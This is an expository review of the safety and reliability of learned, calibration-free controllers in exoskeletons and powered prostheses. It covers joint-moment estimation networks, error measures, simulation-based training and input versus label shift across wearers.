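# Safety and reliability of learned controllers in wearable assistive robots used without personal calibration

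## Wearable assistive robots and what user-independent control means

Wearable assistive robots are powered machines that people strap to the body, or attach in place of a missing limb, to move with less effort or to make movements they could not make alone. Exoskeletons work alongside the limbs using a rigid frame, exosuits do so using cables and fabric, and powered prostheses replace a joint. Software reads sensors many times a second and sets how hard the motors turn. Engineers long wrote this software by hand and then adjusted it to each wearer. Increasingly, they train it in simulation or on recordings of other people moving, and some of these learned controllers are used on new wearers without adjustment. Georgia Tech's *Universal Controller Could Push Robotic Prostheses, Exoskeletons Into Real-World Use* (2024) presented one that needs no training session, no calibration and no adjustment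 of its algorithms.

### Devices and their wearers

Eve, a leg exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft, is a recent example of the rigid kind. US regulators cleared it in August 2026 for adults with spinal cord injury who can work its remote control, according to Kessler Foundation (2026), a research centre that took part in the trial. Eve keeps its own balance, so the wearer needs no crutches, and Wandercraft also offers it to people who cannot control their trunk.

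The ReStore exosuit helps people relearn to walk after a stroke. In their review, *AI in therapeutic and assistive exoskeletons and exosuits*, van der Kooij, van Asseldonk and colleagues (2025) note that exosuits are lighter and more comfortable than rigid frames but give less support. They therefore suit people who keep some movement of their own. Powered orthoses for the hand include Carbonhand, a glove that strengthens a weak grip. The Power Knee is a powered prosthesis for people with an above-knee amputation. Its motor can add energy to a movement, which a passive knee cannot do, and that matters on stairs or when rising from a chair.

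For safety, these categories matter less than how much of the movement depends on the motors. *Review of control strategies for lower-limb exoskeletons to assist gait* (Baud, Manzoori and colleagues, 2021) separates full-support devices, which supply all the torque to legs that cannot move themselves, from partial-assistance devices, which add some torque to legs that can. If Eve's motors stop producing torque halfway through a step, the wearer loses everything that was holding them up. The same fault in a partial-assistance device can remove much less. On one research exoskeleton for the hip and knee, each motor delivers at most 15 newton-metres (N m), while a 75 kg wearer produces hip torques that swing across a range of 150 to 300 N m in most activities. Losing a motor therefore removes a small share of the total, though it may still unsettle someone who was counting on the help.

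This is one reason why full-support devices require a second person. Wearers may use Eve on level indoor floors and adjacent outdoor areas, with a specially trained companion. The ReWalk 7, a full-support exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injury, also requires a certified companion, according to the clearance entry that Innolitics reproduces.

A powered leg prosthesis falls somewhere in between. The wearer has a second leg but no biological knee on the affected side that could take over. In *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees*, Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2014) fitted six people with a prototype that could produce 90 N m at the knee and 100 N m at the ankle, so a wrong command can have a far greater effect than it would with a 15 N m motor.

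The difference also limits where learned controllers can be used. Van der Kooij and colleagues argue that a controller that maps sensor readings directly to torque works only if the wearer starts the movement and needs partial support. Sensors on paralysed legs cannot detect what movement the wearer intends.

### From sensors to torque in one stride

Gait phase is the wearer's position within a stride, from 0 per cent when one heel lands to 100 per cent when the same heel lands again. In a hip exoskeleton, inertial units measure the acceleration and rotation of the pelvis and thigh, while encoders at the motors measure the joint angle. Some devices add insoles that measure pressure under the foot, or electrodes on the skin that detect the electrical activity of muscles (electromyography, or EMG).

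The software between sensors and motor usually has three layers, as *Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control, reducing user effort* (Molinaro, Kang and Young, 2024) describes. A high-level layer recognises the activity, in this case level walking rather than stairs. A mid-level layer computes the torque for the current point in the stride. Soon after the heel lands, this torque is a push that helps carry the body forward over the foot, and later it is a pull that helps swing the leg through. A low-level layer drives the motor to produce that torque. The hip-knee device with the 15 N m motors repeats this cycle 55 times a second, so it issues a new command roughly every 2 per cent of a stride.

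Powered leg prostheses share this hierarchy, as *Environment Classification for Robotic Leg Prostheses and Exoskeletons* describes, though engineers differ on which tasks belong to which layer. *Soft ankle exoskeleton to counteract dropfoot and excessive inversion* puts gait phase detection, which relies on switches under the shoe, in the high-level layer, whereas Baud and colleagues put it in the mid-level layer.

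Errors have different effects in each layer. If the software misclassifies a staircase as a flat floor, every step gets the wrong torque pattern until the classification changes. If the gait phase estimate runs ahead, the right pattern comes early. Van der Kooij and colleagues report that one common method errs by about 5 per cent in free walking, which is some 50 milliseconds in a one-second stride. If the low-level layer fails, a correct command produces the wrong torque. Many designers avoid misclassification by having the wearer choose the activity with a button. Baud and colleagues found this the most common arrangement because it is easy to build and predictable, although the wearer's hands may be busy with crutches.

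Gait phase is meaningful only while steps repeat, and often they do not. The median bout of walking lasts four steps (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024, *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*), and much of the rest of daily movement is turning, shuffling and reaching. Some learned controllers therefore estimate the joint moment instead, which is the turning effort the body produces at a joint, in newton-metres, often divided by body mass (N m/kg). In a laboratory, researchers calculate the moment from the motion of the limbs, tracked by cameras, and the force under the feet, measured by plates in the floor. Wearable sensors miss part of that information, notably the horizontal forces at the ground, so a network has to estimate the moment from what they record.

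### Two measures of error

Two numbers turn up in almost every test of such an estimate. Write m for the true moment at one instant, m̂ for the estimate, m̄ for the average true moment and n for the number of instants. The root-mean-square error is

RMSE = √[ Σ(m̂ − m)² / n ]

which gives the typical size of the error in the units of the moment itself, with large errors weighing more than small ones. The second number,

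R² = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)² / Σ(m − m̄)²

compares the error with how much the moment varies. A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

For their hip device, Molinaro and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.142 N m/kg and an R² of 0.84, averaged over ten people whose data the network had not been trained on. For a wearer of 75 kg, that RMSE is about 11 N m. Since the controller delivered a fifth of the moment it estimated, the error in the delivered torque would be about 2 N m.

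These averages can hide rare, large errors that might cause a fall. In the hip-knee study, Molinaro and colleagues accept that a black-box network could produce large, incorrect joint moments, and they searched for them in roughly ten million instants of use. Large errors were uncommon, with a standard deviation at the hip of 7.8 per cent of the moment's full range. But an error that occurs at one instant in a million would still appear about ten times in a record of that length, perhaps all in the same awkward step.

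### What calibration involves

On a powered leg prosthesis, calibration means a long fitting session. The prototype in Simon and colleagues' study makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper:

τ = −K(θ − θ₀) − Bθ̇

Here τ is the torque, θ the joint angle and θ̇ its speed. Someone must choose the stiffness K, the resting angle θ₀ and the damping B. Each of the two joints needs these three values for each of four parts of the stride in each of five activities, which makes 120 values. Twenty switching rules bring the total to 140. The team found good starting values with three experienced users. Three newcomers then needed changes to only 24 of the 140, but the tuning still took up to five hours.

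Reznick, Best and Gregg (2025) cut a comparable task to under 20 minutes in *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*. Their software lets a prosthetist adjust a few familiar quantities, such as ankle push-off, and calculates the settings for slopes from those for level ground. Only one person with an amputation took part, but if the result holds up, skipping calibration saves much less time than the older figures suggest.

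Exoskeleton researchers have more often used human-in-the-loop optimisation. While the wearer walks, equipment estimates their energy use from their breathing, and an algorithm tries one torque pattern after another to find the one that requires the least energy. Molinaro and colleagues report that this can take tens of minutes or even hours and has to be repeated for each activity. In *Harnessing AI to enhance human mobility*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, Bates gives a figure of 30 to 60 minutes for current algorithms.

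With muscle electrodes, a new user makes a series of gestures on cue to give the software labelled examples. Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) explain in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* that a model trained on other people tends to fail because muscles, the tissue over them, electrode placement and the way people contract their muscles all vary from person to person. Users often have to repeat the calibration on another day, after taking the device off, or when they sweat.

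Developers want to eliminate personal calibration partly because it is expensive and takes skilled staff time, and partly because it keeps the devices from patients. Many people who have had a stroke could not manage the hour on a treadmill that can reasonably be asked of a student volunteer. *Gait quality in prosthesis users is reflected by force-based metrics* describes the tuning of a powered foot as trial and error that can exhaust and frustrate the user, and its measurements, which included sideways sway, showed no significant difference between the tuned and untuned foot. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) observes that researchers usually optimise for a few people and a few tasks, and that the settings do not readily extend to other activities.

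### Fixed, adaptive and pre-tuned controllers

A controller is user-independent if its makers used no data from the eventual wearer and nobody tunes it to that wearer. Adjusting straps and frame length does not count as tuning. The literature has many near-synonyms, including "subject-independent", "cross-user", "zero-shot" and "calibration-free". Molinaro and colleagues enforced this condition in their hip study by letting each participant join only one phase, so nobody tested a network trained on their own movements.

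The term "user-independent" doesn't specify whose data went into the controller, and every participant in that study was able-bodied. The network had also learned from a good deal of data from the same model of exoskeleton, so it was not independent of the device. A controller can also be user-independent without learning. The study's comparison controller replayed torque curves averaged from people in earlier optimisation experiments, and it also needed nothing from a new wearer, as long as someone specified the activity.

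People also confuse user-independence with online adaptation. A fixed controller keeps the same parameters no matter who wears it or for how long. An adaptive controller may start with the same parameters for everyone but changes them as the wearer moves. A pre-tuned controller is adjusted before use, using measurements from the wearer, and may stay fixed afterwards.

Hariri and colleagues tested all of these in an experiment where sixteen able-bodied people steered a cursor with an armband of muscle electrodes. One network, trained on 306 other people, stayed fixed. A variant rescaled the incoming signals using running averages that started at the training group's values and drifted towards the current user's. Other versions received one or five repetitions of each gesture from the user beforehand. The researchers class the drifting variant as calibration-free, in the sense that nobody collects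 data from the user in advance. The difference between fixed and adaptive control matters for safety because a fixed controller is tested with the same software that the next wearer will get, whereas an adaptive controller may, after ten minutes, have settings that nobody has tested.

The results favour dropping calibration. On recorded signals, the best controller with calibration classified 90.6 per cent of gestures correctly and the best without it 73.1 per cent. Yet people reached the targets about equally often with either kind, and took straighter paths without calibration. They could see the cursor and correct it. Wearers of a leg device can also correct its errors, but they have less time to do so, and the consequences can be more serious than having to try again for a target on a screen.

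Some developers of leg exoskeletons also report that their controllers need no tuning for each user. Georgia Tech's *AI-driven universal lower-limb exoskeleton system for community ambulation* describes walking outside the laboratory without user-specific adjustment, and *UniExo* (2026) reports moving a controller from simulation to hardware without retuning it for each user. Patrick Slade, a bioengineer at Harvard, is more doubtful. He says in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that a fixed controller "might help one person and hinder another", and that differences in strength, balance and motor control matter most among patients. Some evidence supports him. In a study of ten stroke survivors that van der Kooij and colleagues cite, software recognised arm movements with 96 per cent accuracy when fitted to the individual and 83 per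 cent when shared across users. Those figures come from recordings, however, and the cursor experiment suggests that such a gap may not persist in use.

### Safety, reliability and assurance

A controller is reliable to the extent that it delivers the intended torque at the intended moment, over a stated period and range of conditions. A device is safe when the risk of injury to the wearer and to people nearby is acceptably low, given what the device does for them. A controller that consistently times its push for a healthy stride would be reliable, but quite possibly dangerous for someone whose stroke has changed when the leg swings. A light hip exoskeleton that cuts out twice an hour and leaves the leg free to move is unreliable, but perhaps safe enough for a wearer who walks well without it.

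Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify believing a device is safe before a new person uses it. Personal calibration provided some of this as a side effect. While Simon and colleagues adjusted their prosthesis, users wore a harness or a belt that a helper could hold. Adjustment continued until the user was comfortable and both the therapist and the prosthetist were satisfied, so two professionals had watched each user walk on the prosthesis by the end. A user-independent controller eliminates the tedious hours of adjustment, but it also removes this check unless someone deliberately restores it.

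Without personal calibration, the evidence for a controller's safety comes from the people who supplied its training data and those who took part in its tests. A new wearer may be heavier, older or weaker than any of them, or may walk in a way that none of them did. Troha (2026) reports that a recent roadmap for controllers of this type, co-written by Aaron Young, who worked on both joint-moment studies, lists safety and training data among the problems to solve before wide adoption. What would justify confidence that the controller is safe for a person it has never measured?

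## Training a controller for people it has never measured

Georgia Tech described its universal controller as needing no training. That was true for the wearer, but the network inside the controller had to be trained on recordings of two dozen other people walking in a laboratory. Developers can also avoid measuring the wearer by training the controller on a simulated human body. With either method, they have to assume something about how a new wearer will move and respond to a push at the hip.

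### From force plates to labels

A network that estimates joint moments learns from examples labeled with the correct moments, which researchers calculate in a laboratory. In their hip-knee study, Molinaro and colleagues attached reflective markers to each participant and to the exoskeleton. Cameras tracked the markers, usually 200 times a second, while plates in the floor and under the treadmill measured the force of the ground on the feet 1,000 times a second. The researchers then used the program OpenSim to fit a jointed model of each participant's skeleton to the markers, which gave each joint's angle at every instant.

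The next step is inverse dynamics, which works backwards from the motion to the effort behind it. In its general form:

τ = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) − JᵀF

Here q is the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations, and F is the force from the ground. M(q) describes how the body's mass is distributed, c combines gravity and the effects of rotation, and Jᵀ converts the ground force into a moment, or turning effort, at each joint. The result, τ, is the moment that muscles and motors together must have produced to move the body as it did. Dividing τ by body mass gives the label for that instant. The hip-knee dataset contains more than 22 million labels for each joint.

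The exoskeleton logged its data separately from the cameras. If the two recordings were misaligned, the labels would be mistimed, and a network trained on them would learn to be early or late. Participants therefore kicked three times at the start of each trial, and the researchers shifted the recordings until the knee movements from both sources matched.

The training recordings should also include people moving with assistance, because assistance changes how they move, but the controller that would provide it does not exist yet. Molinaro and colleagues worked around this in stages. Ten people first did every activity with the motors off, and repeated most of them with simple assistance designed by hand. Five others then wore the device while it was controlled by a preliminary network trained on the first ten. The final network was trained on data from all fifteen. For the earlier hip study,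 Molinaro and colleagues started with recordings of nine people wearing a different hip exoskeleton and converted the sensor readings to suit their own device.

The labels cover the combined moment of muscle and motor because the limb's motion depends on both. This keeps the relationship between sensor readings and moment the same however much the motor helps. On the hip-knee device, the software then subtracts the torque the motors have just delivered to get the wearer's own contribution.

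### A network with a one-second memory

Both studies used a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network for signals that unfold over time. Its basic operation, the dilated causal convolution, is a weighted sum of the current reading and some earlier ones:

y(t) = Σ wᵢ · x(t − d·i), with i running from 0 to k − 1

The signal is x, the weights w are what training adjusts, k is the number of readings in the sum, and d, the dilation, is the spacing between them. "Causal" means that the sum contains no future readings, which a controller could not have. At the first level of the network d is 1, so the sum takes in neighbouring readings. At each further level d doubles, to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each level takes the output of the one below as its input. The network's reach into the past grows quickly this way, without many extra weights. With L levels and two such sums per level, as in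 the standard design, each estimate depends on

1 + 2(k − 1)(2ᴸ − 1)

readings. Scherpereel (2024), in *Enabling Scalable, Versatile, and Robust Control for Robotic Exoskeletons*, a doctoral thesis by one of the lead researchers on the hip-knee study, gives k = 5 and L = 5 for that network. This makes 249 readings, or about 1.2 seconds at 200 readings a second, which is roughly one stride. The hip network used the last 930 milliseconds.

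The memory partly replaces missing sensors. Calculating the hip moment exactly also requires the motion of the knee and ankle, but the hip device has sensors only at the pelvis, thigh and motor. The thigh's motion over the past second gives a good indication of how the lower leg is moving now.

The same network runs separately for each leg, using only that leg's data. In the hip study, Molinaro and colleagues deliberately left out the opposite leg's data because most of the recorded movements were symmetrical. A network given data from both legs at once might have learned to rely on that symmetry, which a new wearer's movements may not have.

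### From estimate to torque

Three simple operations turn the estimate into a command. The software scales it, delays it and smooths it:

τ_exo(t) = smooth[ s · b · m̂(t − Δ) ]

The estimate m̂ is in newton-metres per kilogram, so the software also needs the wearer's body mass, b. At the hip, both devices used a scale s of 0.20 and a delay Δ of 100 milliseconds, and the smoothing filter added another 25 milliseconds. At the knee, the scale was 0.15 and the total delay was 75 milliseconds.

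The controller deliberately delays its assistance at the hip, because a motor does useful work when it pushes in the direction the joint is already turning, and the hip turns fastest some time after its moment peaks. Molinaro and colleagues calculated that a delay of 125 milliseconds could raise the motor's useful work in level walking by 70 per cent. In a pilot test with three people, delays from 75 to 175 milliseconds changed energy use by at most 2.9 per cent. Several pilot users preferred 100 to 150 milliseconds, and the team chose from that range.

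A user-independent controller still contains settings that suited particular people. The network adjusts its estimate to each wearer's movement, but the scale and delay are the same for everyone. A delay of 125 milliseconds is an eighth of a one-second stride but a twelfth of a 1.5-second stride, so a slow walker gets help earlier in the stride. In the hip-knee study, Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that these settings were probably not the best for every activity and may not suit people who are older or disabled.

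### Ten strangers on the hip device

The hip study's 35 conditions were 13 walking speeds from 0.6 to 1.9 metres a second, 14 slopes of up to 15 degrees, and stairs of four heights, up and down. Molinaro and colleagues compared the network's error of 0.142 N m/kg with that of a simpler method, which uses the same average moment curve for everyone doing an activity. They gave this method perfect information about the activity and gait phase, which no real device would have, but the network's error was still 19.8 per cent lower. The average curve is the same for all wearers and strides, so the network could only have had a lower error by following differences between them. This is the study's best evidence that the network responds to a new person's movement without calibration. The advantage was statistically significant for level and downhill walking, but not for uphill walking or stairs.

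Molinaro and colleagues computed the study's R² of 0.84 as the squared correlation between estimate and truth, which differs from the formula in the previous section. Squared correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, so an estimate that was always twice the true value would score a perfect 1, even though the wearer would get twice the intended torque.

The team retrained the network with each of the 35 conditions left out in turn, to test it on conditions it had not seen. The error rose significantly in only three, all at the edges of the range, and R² did not fall significantly in any. The researchers' explanation is that the network keeps the shape of the moment curve beyond the range of its data but gets its size wrong. A fast walker on a steep slope would then get help at about the right time but in the wrong amount.

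The team also measured metabolic energy use in a separate group of ten people, using a network trained on 14 others. On average, wearers used 5.4 per cent less energy on level ground and 10.3 per cent less on a five-degree slope than they did without the device. The standard deviation on level ground was 5.6 percentage points, so if individual results followed a bell curve, about one wearer in six used more energy there with the device than without it.

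Adding participants to the training data kept improving the network, but by less each time. The roughly 30 participants were all able-bodied, so the shrinking gains show only that more able-bodied participants would add little.

### Twenty-eight activities and eight surprises

The hip-knee study extended the method to movements that have no gait phase, such as sideways cuts, squats, tug of war and throwing a medicine ball. Molinaro and colleagues tested ten people. Three of them had also supplied training data, so the team trained a new network for each of them without that person's recordings.

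To find out which activities the network needed, the researchers began with level walking and repeatedly added whichever activity most reduced the error on the others. The most useful addition was standing still in various poses, which according to Scherpereel accounted for 73.5 per cent of the improvement. Standing upright takes almost no moment at the hip or knee, and walking data include few examples of that. The team stopped at 19 activities, when the error was within 5 per cent of what all 28 would give.

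The other nine activities, which included stepping onto a kerb, stepping over an object and climbing stairs, therefore tested the network on unfamiliar movement. It did well, with an average R² of 0.83 at the hip and 0.85 at the knee. However, these were the activities that added least once the rest were in the training set, not a random selection, and this suggests that the set already contained similar movements.

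In a harder test, three people returned to do eight activities that the researchers had designed to be unlike anything in the data, and the hip R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.92. Scherpereel reports poor estimates for three of the eight. During a basketball layup, the estimate had the right shape but the wrong size. During burpees and mountain climbers, in which the hands carry part of the body's weight, both the shape and the size were wrong. The network had no examples of people leaning on their hands, and the pressure insoles may have read poorly with the weight on the tips of the toes. In these cases the estimates fell towards low torque and did not obstruct the wearer, but nothing in the training guarantees the same for other unfamiliar movements.

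One of the eight activities comes closer to a safety test. Participants spun on the spot for ten seconds and then walked back and forth until they were no longer dizzy. The network's estimates remained good despite the irregular steps, although three healthy people recovering from dizziness are a weak substitute for someone with poor balance.

Whether assistance saved energy depends on the comparison. Compared with wearing the device with its motors off, assistance reduced metabolic energy use in all four activities that the team measured, by between 8.0 per cent when lifting a weight and 19.7 per cent when walking uphill. Compared with not wearing the device, it reduced energy use in lifting and running but raised it by 8.0 per cent in level walking. Molinaro and colleagues attribute the increase to the device's weight of seven kilograms, since their lighter hip exoskeleton, with a similarly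 accurate network, had made level walking easier. Weight probably explains most of the increase. Some participants also said that the help at the knee did not feel useful on level ground and was occasionally uncomfortable, which suggests that the controller contributed too.

### How wrong the torque can be

The team's analysis of errors across ten million instants allows an estimate of what a wearer might feel. Take someone of 75 kg and an activity in which the hip moment varies over a range of 3 N m/kg, in the middle of the 2 to 4 that the team found for most activities. The full range is then

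75 kg × 3 N m/kg = 225 N m

One standard deviation of the hip error is 7.8 per cent of the range, or about 17.6 N m. The device delivers a fifth of the estimated moment, so the wearer gets

0.20 × 17.6 N m ≈ 3.5 N m

of wrong assistance. An error three times as large would produce about 10.5 N m, and the 15 N m limit on the motors rules out anything much beyond that. The small scale factor does much to keep these torques modest, and a stronger device with the same network would have less of a safety margin.

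The 7.8 per cent figure ignores the direction of errors, which limits its use as a measure of safety. Molinaro and colleagues calculated each error as the size of the estimate minus the size of the true moment. If the hip is producing 30 N m backwards and the network estimates 30 N m forwards, the error on this measure is zero, although the motor pushes the leg the wrong way. The root-mean-square error does account for direction. At its worst, in activities such as squats and jumps, it was 0.21 N m/kg at the hip, which is about 16 N m for the same wearer and 3 N m of assistance. Large errors of direction cannot have been common, or this figure would be much higher. Neither figure measures how long an error lasts, which matters because the smoothing filter removes most of an error that lasts an instant, but one that persists for a quarter of a second reaches the leg almost in full.

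### Fewer labels from the device

The labels are expensive to collect, and if engineers move a sensor or replace it with a different model, the old recordings no longer match the device and the team has to go back to the gait laboratory. Scherpereel developed a way to avoid this in a 2024 thesis, and Aaron Young's group published the work in *Science Robotics* in November 2025. The method uses recordings of people who wore no exoskeleton, which other laboratories have already made public.

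Those recordings contain motion and joint moments but no exoskeleton sensor data. Software can simulate the sensors by placing virtual ones on the moving skeleton and computing what they would measure. But the simulated signals are too clean, because real sensors are noisy and sit on straps that slip. The device's weight also changes how the wearer walks. The difference between simulated and real data is called a "domain gap", and closing it is called domain adaptation.

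Scherpereel trained two networks to translate, one from simulated to real signals and one back again. In ASME's *Wearable Exoskeleton Uses AI to Assist Human Movement*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Young compares this to translation between languages. No dictionary exists, since nobody can take the same step both with and without the exoskeleton. Two requirements take its place. A further network tries to tell translated signals from genuine ones, and the translator learns to defeat it. And a signal translated there and back should return unchanged, which the training enforces by penalising

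½ [ MSE(R(S(x)), x) + MSE(S(R(y)), y) ]

where S translates simulated signals x into realistic ones, R translates real signals y into simulated ones, and MSE is the mean squared error. The translated signals keep the joint moments of the original recordings as their labels, and a moment estimator can train on them as if they came from the device. Only this estimator runs on the exoskeleton.

The method still needs recordings of people wearing the device, but these don't need labels, so they can be made without cameras or force plates. In one version, Scherpereel also used 5.1 per cent of the available labels, from four people doing four activities. Eight new people then tried the networks on the hip-knee exoskeleton in eight activities. The table shows how much larger the networks' errors were than those of a network trained on all the labels.

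| Training data | Extra error, hip | Extra error, knee |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels, no translation | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Few labels, with translation | 11.0% | 19.5% |
| No device labels, with translation | 25.6% | 32.9% |
| No device labels, simulated sensors only | 63.4% | 54.6% |

The last of these, the simulated-only network, was too unstable at the hip to control the device on a wearer, so Scherpereel calculated its errors from sensor data recorded under another network. This may be the most important safety result in the thesis. In the earlier tests on recordings, the simulated-only network had 49.5 per cent more hip error than the fully trained one, and a network that did run on the device had 35.5 per cent more. An engineer could not have told from those two figures that only the second network was usable. On the device, a wrong estimate produces a wrong torque, which moves the leg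 and changes the next sensor readings, so errors can compound. Tests on recordings do not include this feedback.

According to EPIC Lab's *Keaton and Carlos Published a New Paper in Science Roboitcs*, an announcement from Young's laboratory, the published models cut metabolic cost by 9.5 to 14.6 per cent. The announcement gives no baseline, which matters because the device is heavy. Earlier, walking with assistance had taken less energy than walking with the exoskeleton unpowered, but more than walking without the device.

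Domain adaptation makes it easier to move a controller to a new device, but so far it has helped less with new kinds of wearer. The public and unlabelled recordings all came from able-bodied people, and the eight test participants were able-bodied too. Scherpereel suggests using existing recordings of older people and people with impaired mobility, who could hardly spend a day doing 28 activities in an exoskeleton. That would give the network labels from the relevant groups. However, the translator would still have learned from young adults how wearing the device changes a person's walk, and seven extra kilograms may change an 80-year-old's walk quite differently. In the ASME article, Young says the controller "works for everything, but it's not optimal for anything".

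### Training on a simulated body

The other route needs no labelled recordings from any exoskeleton. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a hip controller entirely on a computer model of a person 170 cm tall and weighing 72 kg. The model has 208 muscles, and its joints can move in 50 independent ways. Each muscle produces a force

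F = F_max · [ a · f_L(L) · f_v(L̇) + f_p(L) ]

where F_max is its strength, a its activation, and L and L̇ its length and the speed at which that length changes. The functions f_L and f_v reduce the active force when the muscle is too long, too short or shortening too fast, and f_p adds the passive pull of stretched tissue. The simulation uses the same laws of motion as inverse dynamics but runs them forwards, from forces to movement. It includes the exoskeleton, joined to the body by springs and dampers that imitate soft straps.

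Three networks train together. One sets target joint angles so that the model copies a recorded movement, another chooses the muscle activations to achieve them, and a small third one controls the exoskeleton. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries many actions and favours those that earn a higher reward. (The muscle network is an exception and learns by reducing its error directly.) For the exoskeleton, the reward at each instant is a weighted sum:

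r = 0.5 r_muscle + 0.1 r_motor + 0.2 r_smooth + 0.75 r_pose + 0.5 r_pelvis + 0.2 r_balance

The terms reward low muscle effort, low motor energy, smooth commands, balance, and keeping joint angles and pelvis position close to the recording. The balance term is highest when the centre of pressure is in the middle of the area under the foot, decreases with distance from there, and is zero outside a set region. Falling also lowers the reward indirectly, because a model that has fallen over cannot match the recorded movement.

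A controller trained on one exact body would probably fail on any other. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the simulation from one run to the next, a technique known as domain randomisation. They changed the strength of the leg muscles, the exoskeleton's mass and friction, and the delay in its sensors, and looked for the controller π with the best average result:

π* = argmax E_μ E [ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]

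Here μ stands for one random choice of these properties, E for an average, and γ for a factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics card.

Luo and colleagues' finished controller is much simpler than Molinaro and colleagues' network. During training, the reward can depend on muscle activations that nobody could measure in a real person, but the controller's only inputs are the angle and speed of each thigh at the current and three previous time steps. These inputs span 30 milliseconds, compared with about a second for Molinaro and colleagues' network. The controller also never estimates a joint moment, which researchers could check against force plates, so they have to judge its torque by its effects on the wearer.

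Eight people took part in each activity. Wearing the exoskeleton reduced their metabolic cost by an average of 24.3 per cent in walking, 13.1 per cent in running and 15.4 per cent in stair climbing, compared with wearing none. Everyone benefited, and the smallest individual reduction in walking was 19.9 per cent, which is more convincing evidence of user-independence than the average.

Luo and colleagues credit this gain mainly to their controller, but the experiment does not isolate the controller's effect. Hardware may also explain part of the difference from the hip study's 5.4 per cent. Luo and colleagues' exoskeleton weighs 3.2 kg, against 4.8 kg for Molinaro and colleagues' hip device, and nobody has reported running both controllers on the same hardware. The energy measurements also came from five-minute bouts at a constant pace, and only one participant did the trial that went from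 walking to running to stairs.

The controller's timing was slightly off in places, so the motor worked against the leg for 40 to 80 milliseconds at a time. This opposing work was only 3.47 per cent of the work delivered in each stride and had little effect on the overall benefit. Luo and colleagues attribute the timing error to soft straps that let the sensors move separately from the thigh. The error appeared on real legs even though they had modelled soft straps in the simulation.

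Other groups have since trained controllers in simulation, as in *UniExo*. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* uses imitation of recorded movement to learn controllers that are not tied to a particular joint.

### Assumptions about the new wearer

A controller trained on other people's data depends on the same sensor readings reflecting the same muscle effort in the new wearer. If two people swing the thigh in the same way but one uses much less muscle, perhaps because the trunk or the other leg is doing the work, the network has little information to distinguish them. The device also assists in proportion to the wearer's own effort, adding a fifth of the moment it estimates. This is sensible for someone whose muscles act at the right time, but if they act at the wrong time, even a perfectly accurate estimate makes the motor reinforce the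 mistake.

Simulation replaces these assumptions with others. Luo and colleagues varied the model's strength, but every version had to copy the same person's movements, taken from ten-second recordings of walking, running and stair climbing. Real people with weak muscles often walk differently. The simulation also assumes that wearers respond to help as the model does, by relaxing the muscles that the motor relieves. The eight participants evidently did something similar, but someone who stiffens against an unexpected push would not.

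Simulation has the advantage that it can represent people who could never complete a day of laboratory recordings, provided somebody knows how they move. Luo and colleagues state that their current controller cannot be applied directly to people with gait impairments or amputations. They propose adapting it by changing the reward and adding a small amount of data from the individual. This would bring back some of the personal measurement that the method was meant to remove.

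## Why the same controller serves some new users worse

A controller that hasn't been calibrated to its wearer works well only if the wearer resembles the people in its training data. Sometimes the difference shows in the sensor readings, as when a stroke survivor swings a stiff leg in an arc and nobody in the training data walked that way. In other cases, the readings look ordinary but the wearer needs a different torque than other people with similar readings. More training data can fix the first problem but often not the second, and most published error rates combine the two.

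### Input shift and label shift

Let x stand for the sensor readings over the last second or so, and y for the correct joint moment. The training data are a sample from

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes how often each pattern of readings occurs, and p(y | x) describes which moments go with a given pattern. Input shift is a change in p(x). A slow walker produces patterns that were rare in a laboratory full of students, though each pattern may still go with the same moment. Label shift is a change in p(y | x), which many machine-learning researchers call concept shift: the pattern is familiar, but the moment that belongs to it has changed.

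An engineer can detect input shift by comparing a new wearer's readings with the stored ones. This comparison can't detect label shift, because the readings match. Software that looks for unfamiliar movement would miss it for the same reason. Detecting label shift requires a separate measurement of y, for instance with force plates.

Training on both kinds of people does not necessarily help. Suppose that a share w of the examples with pattern x come from people whose moment is y_A, and the rest from people whose moment is y_B. A network trained to minimise squared error looks for the estimate m̂ that makes

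w(m̂ − y_A)² + (1 − w)(m̂ − y_B)²

as small as possible, and the answer is the weighted average:

m̂ = w·y_A + (1 − w)·y_B

If the torque is 40 N m in 90 per cent of the training examples and 20 N m in the other 10 per cent, the network's estimate is 38 N m, which is 2 N m too low for the majority and 18 N m too high for the minority. Adding ten times as many people in the same proportions would not change the estimate. Using equal numbers from each group would change it to 30 N m, which is wrong by 10 N m for everyone. To get both groups right, the network needs another sensor that distinguishes them, or some information about the individual.

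### Size, straps and fatigue

Dividing the joint moment by body mass removes much of the effect of weight, but not the effect of height. Someone 190 cm tall has limbs about 19 per cent longer than someone 160 cm tall. Gravity acts on longer levers in the taller person, so the same joint angles correspond to a larger moment per kilogram, which is label shift for a device that measures only joint angles.

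Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Joint moment estimation for hip exoskeleton control*, tried to correct for differences between wearers' bodies on a hip exoskeleton whose only sensors were motor encoders. One network converts the measured moments in the training data into a quantity that depends less on the individual body. A second learns to estimate this quantity from joint motion, and a third uses the wearer's height and mass to turn the estimate back into a moment. The error was 0.118 N m/kg, which was 6.5 per cent lower than without body data and 8.3 per cent lower than when the team simply added height and mass to the inputs. Simply adding them was slightly worse than leaving them out, possibly because height and mass almost identify each participant in a small group, so a network can learn that person's habits instead of the effect of size.

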